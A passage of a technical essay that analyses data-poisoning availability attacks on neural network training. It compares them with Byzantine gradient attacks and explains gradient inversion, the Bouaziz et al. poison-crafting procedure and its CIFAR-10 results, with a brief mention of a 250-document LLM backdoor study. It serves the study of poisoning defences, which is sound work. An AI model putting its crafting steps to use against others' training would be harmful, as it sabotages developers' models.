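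This doesn't carry over directly to ordinary training, even though every honest sample there comes from the same source. The algorithm needs to know which messages come from the same worker so that it can average out each worker's noise over time, and a learner that draws anonymous samples can't do this. Their result for a single dataset in which $b$ of $m$ samples are poisoned is a closer match. The permanent excess loss in that case is of order $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$, so the natural variation between samples is enough to hide a poisoner's influence.

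### How the model does on new data

A model can fit its training data well and still fail on new data. The generalisation error is the difference between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) study how attackers affect this error and find a gap between poisoned data and false gradients. They use uniform stability, which is the largest expected difference in loss on any test sample that can result from changing one sample in the honest training data. The generalisation error is at most this large, so a lower value is better.

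The setting has $n$ workers, $f$ of whom misbehave, and each honest worker holds $m$ samples. The server uses the robust rule SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ vectors that agree most closely. The loss is convex and smooth, no permitted sample has a gradient longer than $C$, and training takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\gamma$. Without attackers, the instability shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. Misbehaving workers add a term that does not shrink. This term is of order $\gamma C^2 T f/(n-f)$ under data poisoning, while under Byzantine failures it is at least of order $\gamma C^2 T\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once $f$ reaches a third of $n$.

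For $n = 100$ and $f = 40$, these expressions are $40/60 \approx 0.67$ and $\sqrt{40/20} \approx 1.41$. They omit constant factors, which could easily cancel the roughly twofold difference between them. The last two columns below use the explicit constants from the proofs and apply to large local datasets.

| $f$ out of 100 | $f/(n-f)$ | $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | Poisoning adds at most | A Byzantine attack adds at least |
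|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.52 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| 46 | 0.85 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| 48 | 0.92 | 3.46 | 1.85 | 2.73 |

With 40 misbehaving workers, the Byzantine attack is thus provably worse by about 28 per cent. The gap grows without limit only when $n$ is large and $f$ is close to $n/2$. When $f$ is below $n/3$, Boudou and colleagues' best lower bound for Byzantine failures is within a constant factor of the one for poisoning, and they leave open whether a larger gap exists.

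Their Byzantine attackers can make a single honest sample determine whether the model moves at full speed or hardly at all, which a poisoner cannot do. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are attackers, 30 honest workers have the gradient $C$, and the other 30 have $-C$, so the honest average is zero. The attackers all send about $2.06\,C$. The 60 vectors that agree most closely are then the attackers' 40 and 20 of the honest ones at $C$, and the server moves the model against their average, $1.71\,C$. If one sample changes so that one honest worker's gradient falls slightly below $C$, the attackers notice and send a huge number instead. The server discards their vectors, and the average drops to almost zero.

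A poisoner can't send $2.06\,C$, because no permitted sample has a gradient longer than $C$. It also can't react to the change, because the poisoned datasets are fixed before training. A single changed sample can still make the server switch from one group of workers to another, but the two groups differ in at most $f$ of their $n-f$ members, which gives the order $f/(n-f)$. Neither limitation affected the loss bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues, because ordinary-looking data can mislead the server about the right direction by the same order of magnitude as an extreme vector can.

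Boudou and colleagues checked their formulas numerically on a model with one weight, using 15 workers with one sample each, 5 training steps and between 1 and 7 misbehaving workers. Under poisoning, the measured generalisation error closely matched the theoretical maximum. A tailored Byzantine attack produced a much larger error, even with fewer than five attackers, where the theory proves no difference in order. The experiment uses the worst case constructed for the proofs, so it confirms the formulas but does not measure the gap on real data. For real data, they cite earlier studies in which Byzantine attacks reduced test accuracy more than poisoning did. Those studies mostly compare purpose-built vectors such as Little is Enough with simple label flipping, which is far from the strongest poisoning available.

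For non-convex losses they have only upper bounds, which apply to SGD with a learning rate of $c/(Lt)$ at step $t$, where $c$ is a constant and $L$ again limits how fast the gradient changes. With $n = 100$, $f = 40$, $c = 1$ and large datasets, the bound for Byzantine failures is at least 1.46 times the bound for poisoning. The gap remains unproven for deep networks because a higher upper bound does not prove that any attack reaches it.

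A small generalisation error also doesn't mean that a model works well. A network reduced to guessing does equally badly on training data and new data, so its generalisation error is about zero. Boudou and colleagues note that under plain averaging, fixed poisoned data add no instability, although such data can raise the loss without limit. Their gap is therefore not evidence that poisoning is too weak for an availability attack.

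The proof for poisoning also doesn't cover an attacker who crafts new samples at every step, as in the study by Bouaziz and colleagues. It compares two training runs in which the corrupt workers hold the same data, but this attacker could respond to the sample that differs between the runs with different poison. The cap on gradient length still applies, so the two runs can drift apart by at most $2\gamma C$ per step, which limits the instability to 2 in the table's units. The Byzantine attack provably exceeds this limit with 46 or 48 attackers out of 100. With 34 or 40, its guaranteed effect is below the limit, and a poisoner who reacts at every step might match that effect.

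The cap $C$ must be at least as large as the longest gradient any permitted sample can produce. In the worst case constructed for the proof, honest gradients are already that long. In a deep network they may be far shorter, so the cap would restrain a poisoner much less than in the proof.

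## How are samples built to produce a chosen gradient?

For convex losses, the attacker can build samples by labelling inputs with a false model. This fails for a deep network, so the attacker has to search for suitable samples numerically. Bouaziz and colleagues do this with gradient inversion, a technique privacy researchers developed to recover other people's training data.

### Recovering a picture from its gradient

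Participants in federated learning share gradients so that their data can stay private. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that a gradient can give the data away. The eavesdropper, who may be the server itself, knows the weights $\theta$ and receives a gradient $g^*$ that a participant computed on a private picture. They start with random pixels $x$ and a random label $y$, compute the gradient of this dummy sample, and measure its distance from the one they received:

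$$\lVert \nabla_\theta L(h_\theta(x), y) - g^* \rVert^2 .$$

They then adjust the dummy sample to shrink the distance, and repeat. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues ran 1,200 iterations per picture on networks with random weights, and the noise turned into almost exact copies of the private pictures.

The search uses the derivative of the distance with respect to each pixel to decide how to change that pixel. The distance already contains a gradient, so this requires differentiating twice. That is awkward for the many networks built from ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero because they pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones.

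Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, made the method work on trained networks with ReLU units. They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already fits the sample, while its direction can carry a lot of information about the content. Their search therefore ignores length and minimises one minus the cosine between the two gradients. It also keeps pixels within the valid range and uses the Adam optimiser. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine gave more faithful pictures than the squared distance (20.1 against 15.1 decibels, a standard measure of image quality). Replacing Adam with the optimiser used by Zhu and colleagues lowered the score to 5.1.

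### A target that no data produced

The eavesdropper knows that a perfect answer exists, because a real picture produced the gradient, but a poisoner who invents a gradient has no such guarantee. A single fully connected layer is enough to show how the search can fail. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant called the bias. Geiping and colleagues prove that anyone who has the layer's gradient can calculate its input by dividing the weight gradients of one output by the bias gradient of the same output.

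Take a layer with the inputs $(2, 1)$ and three outputs, for which a real sample gives these gradients:

| Output | Weight gradients | Bias gradient | Weights divided by bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(-0.6,\; -0.3)$ | $-0.3$ | $(2,\; 1)$ |
| 2 | $(0.4,\; 0.2)$ | $0.2$ | $(2,\; 1)$ |
| 3 | $(0.2,\; 0.1)$ | $0.1$ | $(2,\; 1)$ |

The divisions give the same input for all three outputs. Subtracting 0.5 from every gradient, as Little is Enough would if every coordinate had the same deviation, changes the results to $(1.375,\; 1)$, $(0.33,\; 1)$ and $(0.75,\; 1)$. A sample has only one input, so no single sample produces this gradient.

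Some poisoning methods take their target gradients from real data. *Witches' Brew*, which makes a network misclassify one chosen picture, uses poison fixed in advance whose gradient matches that picture's gradient. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradients of real pictures on a deliberately damaged copy of the model, then searches for samples whose gradients match them.

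The poisoner has one advantage over the eavesdropper, because any permitted sample with the right gradient will do for poisoning, while the eavesdropper needs one particular picture. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the gradient of a single picture points in much the same direction as that of a whole batch with the same label. This similarity can make the private picture hard to tell apart from other candidates, but it does not hinder a poisoner. *CENSOR* (2025), a study of defences against gradient inversion, tests five attacks and finds that most recover pictures only early in training. Such failures are little evidence about poisoning, because a search can miss the private picture and still find a sample with a very similar gradient.

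### One step of the attack

At every training step, the attacker of Bouaziz and colleagues goes through the following procedure:

1. The attacker estimates the honest mean gradient $\hat g$ from a batch of auxiliary data, along with the deviations $\sigma$ if the attack is Little is Enough.
2. The attacker chooses one of the three false gradients and with it a mismatch function.
3. Starting from some set of pictures and labels, the attacker computes their average gradient $p$ and lets Adam change the pixels so that the mismatch falls.
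4. After each change, the attacker clips the pixels to the valid range: anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 255 becomes 255. The search then returns to the third step until the attacker ends it.
5. The attacker adds the finished samples to the honest batch.

Once the learner has updated the weights, the attacker starts again.

Clipping keeps pixel values within the allowed range but does not make them whole numbers. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file must also round them, which changes the gradient slightly. Labels are harder to optimize, because Adam moves in small steps and there are no labels between "cat" and "truck". Zhu and colleagues searched over a list of class probabilities instead, but a learner that accepts only definite labels would reject such a list. An attacker could run the search once with each of the ten labels and keep the best result. Bouaziz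 and colleagues do not say how they choose the labels.

Text would be harder still. In their language experiments, Zhu and colleagues searched over the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, then replaced each list with the nearest real word. A poisoner has to submit those words, not just read them as an eavesdropper does, and their gradient may be quite different from that of the numbers the search found.

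### What the three objectives leave free

Write $m = (1-\alpha)\hat g + \alpha p$ for the combined gradient the attacker expects. Bouaziz and colleagues give one mismatch function for each false gradient:

| Attack | Function to minimise | A perfect match requires | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $\cos(m, \hat g)$ | $m$ points exactly against $\hat g$ | The length of $m$ |
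| Orthogonal gradient | $\cos(m, \hat g)^2$ | $m$ is at a right angle to $\hat g$ | The length of $m$ and its direction within the right angle |
| Little is Enough | $\lVert p - \hat g + z^{max}\sigma\rVert^2$ | $p$ equals the target in every coordinate | How the samples divide the work between them |

For a network with 1.6 million weights, $p$ must satisfy one equation for the orthogonal gradient, 1.6 million for Little is Enough, and one fewer than that for gradient ascent, which also requires a minimum length.

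Geiping and colleagues apply the cosine to the dummy gradient itself, so its length has no effect. Here the cosine applies to the combined gradient, and the poison's length still matters, because a short $p$ leaves $m$ pointing almost exactly along $\hat g$. As a result, at low poisoned fractions, a poison gradient that slows learning can score worse than one that leaves the honest contribution intact. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the search can reach two gradients. The first points exactly against $\hat g$ and is 50 times as long. It cuts the combined gradient from $0.99\,\hat g$ to $0.49\,\hat g$, which halves the speed of learning, but $m$ still points along $\hat g$, so the cosine is 1, the worst possible value. The second is at a right angle to $\hat g$ and 99 times as long. It leaves the honest contribution of $0.99\,\hat g$ unchanged and adds an equally long sideways component, which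 lowers the cosine to 0.71.

The sideways gradient scores better on both cosine objectives, although to a first approximation it doesn't slow learning. When the poison cannot reach the halting length, gradient ascent and the orthogonal gradient therefore steer the search in the same direction. This may partly explain why Bouaziz and colleagues saw the two behave alike at 1 per cent.

Minimizing the squared distance to the target can favor a longer gradient over a better-aligned one. Suppose the target is 100 units long, far beyond anything a permitted sample can reach. A gradient of length 5 that points exactly at the target has a squared distance of $95^2 = 9{,}025$. A gradient of length 10 with a cosine of only 0.6 to the target has a smaller squared distance, $100 - 1{,}200 + 10{,}000 = 8{,}900$. With a distant target, the search in effect selects the sample with the largest gradient in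 roughly the right direction. Little is Enough can easily produce such a distant target, because averaging sets no limit on $z^{max}$.

### Which gradients a picture can produce

Bouaziz and colleagues describe the attacker's limits as three sets, each inside the next:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\mathcal F) \;\subseteq\; \nabla_\theta L(\mathcal X \times \mathcal Y) \;\subseteq\; \mathbb R^d .$$

The largest set, $\mathbb R^d$, contains every vector with one entry per weight, and a gradient attacker can send any of them. The middle set contains the gradients of all possible samples, including pictures with absurd pixel values. The smallest set contains only the gradients of samples in the feasible set $\mathcal F$. Narrowing $\mathcal F$, for example to pictures that resemble real ones, can only shrink this set of gradients.

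Nobody has a usable description of the two inner sets for a deep network, but counting dimensions shows how little of the gradient space they fill. If a single number controls the position of a point in a room, varying that number moves the point along a curve that misses almost every spot in the room. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such numbers, its pixel values. For each label, the tested network's reachable gradients therefore form a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions in a space of 1.6 million, and a target chosen without regard to that surface will almost certainly lie off it.

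With several samples, the attacker only needs their average gradient to match the chosen one. The attacker would need 521 pictures to have as many pixel values as the network has weights. If 1 per cent of the batch is poisoned, the batch would need about 52,000 pictures, more than the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Even 521 pictures might not be enough, because pixel values have limits and different pixels can have overlapping effects on the gradient. The average gradient also can't be longer than the longest gradient a single permitted sample can produce.

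The attacker can't match the chosen gradient exactly, but doesn't need to. By the earlier inner-product condition, a small step raises the loss if the poison gradient has a large enough component opposite the honest mean, regardless of its components in the other 1.6 million directions. Whether an image can produce a large enough component depends on how long its gradient can get, which can be worked out by hand for the last layer.

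### The output layer by hand

The last layer of the tested network receives a list $h$ of 64 numbers, called features, from the layer before. It computes ten scores $s = Wh + b$, one per class, where $W$ holds the 640 weights and $b$ the biases. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the label $y$:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad L = -\log q_y = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j} .$$

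The derivative of $L$ with respect to $s_i$ is $q_i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the label. With $e_y$ for the vector that has a 1 at the label and zeros elsewhere, the derivatives together are $q - e_y$. Each score $s_i$ changes by $h_k$ per unit of the weight $W_{ik}$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_W L = (q - e_y)\,h^\top .$$

The earlier three-output example was a layer of this type, with $q = (0.7,\; 0.2,\; 0.1)$, the first class as the label and $h = (2,\; 1)$. ReLU features are never negative, so only the label's row of the gradient has negative entries. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) used this pattern to read a private picture's label directly from its gradient. On CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, this method was right every time, while the search of Zhu and colleagues found the correct label in 83.3 per cent of trials. The pattern also restricts a poisoner, because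 through this layer a sample can only push its own label's score up and the others down.

The length of the gradient is the length of $q - e_y$ times the length of $h$. The other probabilities add up to $1 - q_y$, so the sum of their squares is at most $(1-q_y)^2$, and

$$\lVert \nabla_W L\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt2\,(1-q_y)\,\lVert h\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\lVert h\rVert .$$

In the example, the gradient has length 0.84. Changing the label to the third class, which the network gives the lowest probability, increases the length to 2.59. With these features, the length can't exceed 3.16 for any label or probabilities.

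Let $G$ be the honest mean gradient of this layer. To cancel it, the poison needs a gradient of length $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\lVert G\rVert$, so at least one poisoned sample must have features of length

$$\lVert h\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt2\,\alpha}\,\lVert G\rVert .$$

That is $70\,\lVert G\rVert$ at 1 per cent and $6.4\,\lVert G\rVert$ at 10 per cent. How extreme such a sample is depends on the length of $G$ relative to the features of ordinary pictures. With 1 per cent of the batch, an attacker needs features seven times the usual length if $G$ is a tenth as long as typical features, but only 0.7 times the usual length if $G$ is a hundredth as long. An attacker who may submit any pixel values can make the features almost as long as they like, since a ReLU network's features grow roughly in proportion to its input when the input is large. The pixel ceiling of 255 prevents this.

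The bound assumes that the poison gradient points exactly against $G$, but a single sample's gradient rarely can. Its rows are all multiples of the same $h$, while the average gradient of many honest samples can have up to nine independent rows. If $G$ has nine independent components of equal strength, the best cosine a single sample can reach is one third, and the required feature length at 1 per cent rises from 70 to 210 times $\lVert G\rVert$. Several different samples can divide the components among them.

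### Why late gradients are easier to cancel

As the network improves, $1-q_y$ shrinks for honest samples, and so do their gradients. Geiping and colleagues observed that images have much smaller gradients in a trained network than in an untrained one. They also found that a dishonest server could restore the gradients' length by swapping two rows of the last layer, so that a correct label acts as a wrong one. A poisoner can get the same effect by mislabelling a sample.

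If a two-class network assigns a picture's correct class a probability of 0.99, $q - e_y$ is $(-0.01,\; 0.01)$ with the correct label and $(0.99,\; -0.99)$ with the wrong one. The second vector is $-99$ times the first. For a given picture, the gradients of the earlier layers are proportional to $q - e_y$, so they change by the same factor. The gradient of one mislabelled copy therefore cancels those of 99 correctly labelled copies in every layer, and the attacker needs no search.

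But cancelling the gradient at this point does little harm. If the probability falls to 0.9, the factor shrinks from $-99$ to $-9$, and the 99 honest copies push the probability back up. The network settles at 99 per cent confidence and still classifies the picture correctly. A real batch contains many different pictures, and a crafted sample can have much longer features than a mislabelled copy, but freezing a network that has already learned its task still leaves a working model. To ruin it, the attacker has to keep increasing its loss while the honest gradients get longer and harder to overcome.

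### What Little is Enough can't match

The entries of $q - e_y$ add up to zero. For each feature, the weight gradients of the ten classes therefore also add up to zero, both for a single sample and for any average of samples. Little is Enough subtracts a positive multiple of $\sigma$ from every entry, so these sums are not zero in its target, and no number of samples can match the target exactly in the last layer.

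Suppose there are three classes, the deviations for one feature are $(1,\; 0.5,\; 0.3)$ and $z$ is 10. Ignoring the honest mean, the target is $(-10,\; -5,\; -3)$, and the closest values that add up to zero are $(-4,\; 1,\; 3)$. The poison can't supply the remaining $-6$ for each class. If a gradient attacker sent that part, it would raise all three weights, and therefore all three scores, by the same amount. The probabilities wouldn't change, so the poisoner loses nothing by missing it. The squared distance still includes it, so a large remaining mismatch doesn't by itself mean that the poison is weak.

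### The cost of searching at every step

Each iteration of the search computes the gradients of the poisoned samples and differentiates them again with respect to the pixels. Geiping and colleagues used 4,800 iterations for most of their reconstructions and up to 24,000 for some. With $K$ iterations per search, an attacker who supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch computes $K\alpha$ sample gradients for every one that the learner computes. At 4,800 iterations, $K\alpha$ is 48 for an attacker with 1 per cent of the batch and about 2,300 for one with 48 per cent. Each of the attacker's gradients also takes more computation than an ordinary one because of the second differentiation.

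The iterations also have to run one after another. If the learner trains for 50 epochs on 40,000 pictures in batches of 100, training takes 20,000 steps. The attacker would then need 96 million iterations, which would take five and a half days at five milliseconds each. An experimenter can pause training until the samples are ready, but a live system would keep updating the weights, so late samples would have been built for weights that the network no longer has.

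A poisoner can probably use fewer iterations than an eavesdropper, who needs a recognisable picture. The weights change little from one step to the next, so the previous samples may be a good starting point. Optimising one sample and submitting many copies also reduces computation, but it limits the averages the attacker can reach. Searching for many different samples at once tends to be slow. Zhu and colleagues needed more iterations for larger batches, which they attribute to the many orders in which the same samples can appear, and they found that updating one sample at a time helped.

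Bouaziz and colleagues do not report how many iterations they used, so it is unclear how much compute their attack takes. They say the search is computationally intense and that this kept them from testing larger models and datasets. They suggest looking for methods that need less compute, possibly ones that do not imitate a gradient attack.

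## How much poison is needed, and how far must it depart from real data?

On a small enough problem, the attacker can try every possible sample instead of using gradient inversion. Bouaziz and colleagues begin with such a problem, called XOR ("exclusive or"). Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is above 0.5. Diagonally opposite quarters of the unit square therefore have the same label.

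Bouaziz and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 such points, computing each step from all the points at once. They then laid a regular grid over the square, gave every grid point the wrong label and tested the points one at a time. For each test they added enough copies of the point to make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, took one more training step and measured the accuracy. At 10 per cent, which takes 111 copies, the most harmful point brought accuracy close to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. At 0.5 per cent, or 5 copies, one step was not enough to do this. They state that several steps would be, but their plots cover only one.

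Once a network has finished training, the honest gradients nearly cancel, so the poison alone determines the next step. That step is twenty times as long at 10 per cent poison as at 0.5 per cent. Twenty steps at the lower fraction would cover roughly the same distance if the honest data didn't pull the network back between them. The test shows that poison can hurt a network that has already learned its task. It measures accuracy immediately after the poisoned step, so it doesn't show how quickly further honest training would repair the damage.

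Bouaziz and colleagues concede that 10 per cent is a high fraction. Accuracy on this problem is also easy to reduce to chance, because there are only two classes and the network only has to mislabel two of the four quarters.

### Three attacks on an image classifier

The main experiment uses the same set-up as the direct gradient attacks: CIFAR-10, 50 epochs, four runs per setting and seven poisoned fractions from 0.01 to 0.48. The network is small, with two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Bouaziz and colleagues divide the data into a training part, a validation part and an auxiliary part for the attacker. As a control, they also add images made of random pixel values, because a batch with 1 per cent junk might harm training even if the junk was not designed to.

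With SGD and plain averaging, the two kinds of attacker achieved the following at 1 per cent:

| Attack | False gradients: best validation accuracy | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.1% | Slightly slower training at most |
| Orthogonal gradient | 10.2% | Slightly slower training at most |
| Little is Enough | 10.2% | Three of four runs diverged |

A run diverges when its training steps change the weights so much that the network stops working. Every sample that caused this was a valid image with a valid label.

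Larger fractions of poison were more effective, making validation accuracy either rise more slowly or collapse earlier. Gradient ascent still did not reduce the network to guessing in the runs that Bouaziz and colleagues plot. Even when accuracy collapsed, the network had learned something first, whereas under the direct gradient attacks accuracy stayed at the level of guessing throughout.

### Why only one attack worked

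Bouaziz and colleagues do not explain why Little is Enough did so much better, but the search objectives suggest a reason. The Little is Enough search favours samples with very long gradients, while the other two searches score only the angle of the combined gradient. Under SGD, a longer gradient produces a longer step, and steps that are too long can make a network fail whatever their direction.

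A model with one weight shows how. Let it predict $y$ as $wx$, with the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, and let every honest sample be $x=1$, $y=2$, so that the best weight is 2. Each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by

$$1-\eta\,\overline{x^2},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average of $x^2$ over the batch. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1 and no poison, the factor is 0 and the model is perfect after one step. Now replace 1 per cent of the batch with the sample $x=11$, $y=22$. Its label is correct, but $\overline{x^2}$ rises to 2.2 and the factor becomes $-1.2$. Each step now overshoots by more than the last, and after twenty steps the error is 38 times as large as at the start. With $x=10$ the factor is $-0.99$ and training still converges, though very slowly.

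An ordinary classifier differs from this model because cross-entropy caps the derivative at the output. But in a deep network, each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights of the other layers, so a step that makes the weights larger also tends to make the next gradients larger. Divergence can therefore reinforce itself even with cross-entropy. Bouaziz and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they compare optimisers. They say that training with Adam, which rescales the gradients, cannot diverge as abruptly.

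If this is what happened, the learning rate matters a lot. At a rate of 0.1, the one-weight model diverges only when the poisoned input exceeds 43.6, compared with about 10 at a rate of 1. Keeping the rate that works best without poison allows a clean comparison, but that rate may be close to the point where training becomes unstable. A developer whose run diverged would probably lower the rate and start again, perhaps without suspecting an attack.

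### What "1 per cent" means

In the abstract of the journal version, Bouaziz and colleagues claim a worst-case availability attack with a minority of poisoned points, "as low as 1%". Of the three attacks, the results support this figure only for Little is Enough, and only against one small network trained with SGD, averaging and a fixed learning rate. Even in that setting, the claim held in only three of four runs.

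Four runs are enough to show that the attack can work. If honest training diverged once in twenty runs, which would be a lot for a well-chosen learning rate, three or more failures in four runs would happen by chance about once in 2,000 attempts. But four runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the attack works. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a success rate of three in four is 19 to 99 per cent. The runs also differ in their initial weights, their data split and the starting point of the attacker's search, any of which could explain why the fourth run did not fail.

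Bouaziz and colleagues plot means with standard errors, but averages summarise results like these poorly. If three runs ended at 10 per cent accuracy and the fourth at 60, the mean would be 22.5 with a standard error of 12.5, and no run would have ended near the mean. The number of diverging runs is therefore more informative than the plotted mean.

The true minimum could be lower than 1 per cent, since that was the smallest fraction tested on images. The figure is also the attacker's share of each batch, so it doesn't show how many samples the attacker makes in total. Suppose 40,000 training pictures arrive in batches of 99, and the attacker adds one new picture to each batch. Over 50 epochs the attacker would submit about 20,200 pictures, a third of all the distinct pictures the network sees. An attack that succeeds early needs far fewer, because samples submitted after the collapse don't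 matter. Still, poisoning 1 per cent of every batch takes much more effort than poisoning 1 per cent of a dataset once.

### How close to a real picture

A valid image can look like anything, including coloured noise that a person would notice at once. To find out how much the attacker depends on this freedom, Bouaziz and colleagues ran Little is Enough against SGD and averaging with three feasible sets, each contained in the one before:

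- all arrays of numbers of the right size, with no limit on the values;
- all valid images, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255;
- valid images within a small distance of some picture in the auxiliary dataset.

The attack became weaker with each restriction. This was expected, since a smaller set of allowed samples cannot contain a better match to the false gradient. But it was not guaranteed, because the best match may not be the most harmful sample, and a search may miss it. The result shows that the upper limit on pixel values limits the attack, a protection that a learner loses if it accepts unbounded inputs. The comparison uses accuracy at the end of training, and keeping the best earlier version of the model reduced the damage.

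It is unclear how strict the third set was, because the study uses two different scales for pixel values. The preprint, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Naturally Makes Data Poisons* (Bouaziz, El Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), defines the set by an L1 norm of at most 32/255, and the journal version keeps that definition. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all 3,072 pixel values. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, as the definition of the valid images requires, the smallest possible change is 1, which exceeds 32/255 (about 0.125), so the set would contain only unaltered auxiliary pictures. If values run from 0 to 1, as they do in the noise control, the attacker may change the whole picture by a total of 32 brightness levels. For example, the attacker could change one value by 32 or 32 values by 1 each, and nobody would see the difference.

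In research on altered images, limits expressed in 255ths usually refer to the L∞ norm, which restricts each pixel value separately. Under that norm, every value could change by up to 32 levels, making the total change up to 3,072 times what the L1 norm allows. The picture would look grainy but would usually remain recognisable. The printed norm may therefore be a mistake, and only the experiment's code could confirm which norm was used. Until then, the result supports the ordering of the three sets but doesn't establish how much alteration an attacker needs.

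The third set also restricts only the image. The attacker may still label a nearly unchanged photo of a cat as a truck, which anyone checking the labels would catch. Some poisoned samples do pass such a check, such as those in *Witches' Brew*, but those were designed to change a single prediction.

### How much the attacker must know about the honest data

In their preprint, Bouaziz and colleagues remarked that the size of the auxiliary dataset matters little once it is large enough, but they gave no figures for this and dropped the remark from the journal version. There, they only called for experiments with mismatched auxiliary data or none at all.

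The dropped remark is statistically plausible. Little is Enough needs an estimate of each coordinate's standard deviation. For roughly normal values, 100 samples give it to within about 7 per cent and 1,000 samples to within about 2 per cent, so more data soon adds little precision. The honest mean is harder to estimate when it is small compared with the variation between samples, but if the multiplier $z$ is large, the mean is only a small part of the target.

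Collecting more auxiliary data would not help if they are the wrong kind. Suppose an attacker's pictures differ enough from the training set that the estimate $\hat g$ is as long as the honest mean $g$ but has a cosine of only 0.5 with it. With 1 per cent of the batch poisoned, a poison gradient of $-99\,\hat g$ would halt training if the estimate were right. Here it only halves the progress along $g$, and the attacker needs $-198\,\hat g$ to stop it. Such an error would most affect gradient ascent, where the required length is hard to reach even with matching data.

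An attack that works by making training diverge might depend much less on its auxiliary data. In the one-weight model, the sample $x=11$ disrupts training whatever the exact values of the honest inputs, as long as they are of ordinary size. If the network on CIFAR-10 failed for a similar reason, a poor auxiliary dataset might have worked nearly as well as a good one. The attack would then be more practical than its threat model suggests. Running it with mismatched auxiliary data would test this directly.

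Even auxiliary data that matches the training data can become misleading during training. The network learns only from the training pictures, so once it begins to memorise them, their gradients shrink faster than those of the auxiliary pictures. The attacker then overestimates the honest gradient and aims for a larger malicious gradient than necessary. This does no harm to an attacker who can send any vector, but one who can only add pictures may be aiming for a gradient that no picture can produce.

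### What share could a real attacker hold?

Bouaziz and colleagues admit that a realistic value of $\alpha$ is hard to estimate, since attackers try not to be noticed, but argue that it could be much higher than a fraction of a per cent. Developers train on text and images from the web or from users, many of whom are not genuine. They cite estimates that bots make up 5 to 15 per cent of Twitter users. They add that organised campaigns may employ as many as 2 million people full-time, each running tens of accounts by hand to avoid looking automated. They expect the share of stealthy malicious participants to be similar to that of bots, if not higher.

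This is a reason to distrust scraped data, but we can't use it to estimate $\alpha$, partly because accounts differ in how much they post. If 10 per cent of accounts are bots, they write 53 per cent of the posts if they post ten times as often as everyone else, and 1.1 per cent if they post a tenth as often. Most bots also have nothing to do with poisoning, and those that do would have to work for the same attacker. The developer may also remove duplicates and spam, and mix what is left with data from elsewhere. Suppose that bots write 10 per cent of a platform's posts, one bot post in a hundred is part of the attack, and the platform supplies 5 per cent of the training data. The attacker's share is then 0.005 per cent, which is one two-hundredth of the lowest fraction in the experiment.

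Poisoning a share of the dataset also differs from poisoning the same share of every batch. If 1 per cent of a large dataset is poisoned and the learner draws batches of 100 samples at random, 37 per cent of batches contain no poison and 26 per cent contain two or more poisoned samples. The attacker in the experiment adds poison to every batch, and each poisoned sample arrives at the training step it was built for. A bot account can't guarantee either by posting more.

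In another of their examples, a few users of a Reddit community where people count upwards wrote more than 160,000 posts. They unintentionally earned a token of their own in GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that divides text into the units the model reads. A small group can therefore affect a large model. Because 160,000 short posts are a tiny part of a web-scale collection of text, the example is evidence that a small share can matter, but it doesn't show that attackers can obtain a large share.

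For some attacks, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* (Harvey, 2025) reports an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A backdoor can survive on few examples because ordinary training data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove it. An availability attack has to counteract the effect of all the honest samples, which under averaging grows with their share of the batch.

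## Do the optimiser and the architecture decide whether poisoning succeeds?

The network that collapsed at 1 per cent poison was a small convolutional network trained with plain SGD. When Bouaziz and colleagues trained the same network with Adam, their poisoned samples slowed its learning but did not reduce its accuracy to chance. Two of their attacks ruined a vision transformer that was also trained with Adam, but Little is Enough, which had worked under SGD, did not.

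### How far one gradient can move a weight

SGD multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so a gradient a thousand times the usual size moves a weight a thousand times the usual distance. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

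$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} .$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient for one weight, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. Adam also corrects both averages early in training, when few gradients have gone into them. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ would both grow a hundredfold and the step would stay the same.

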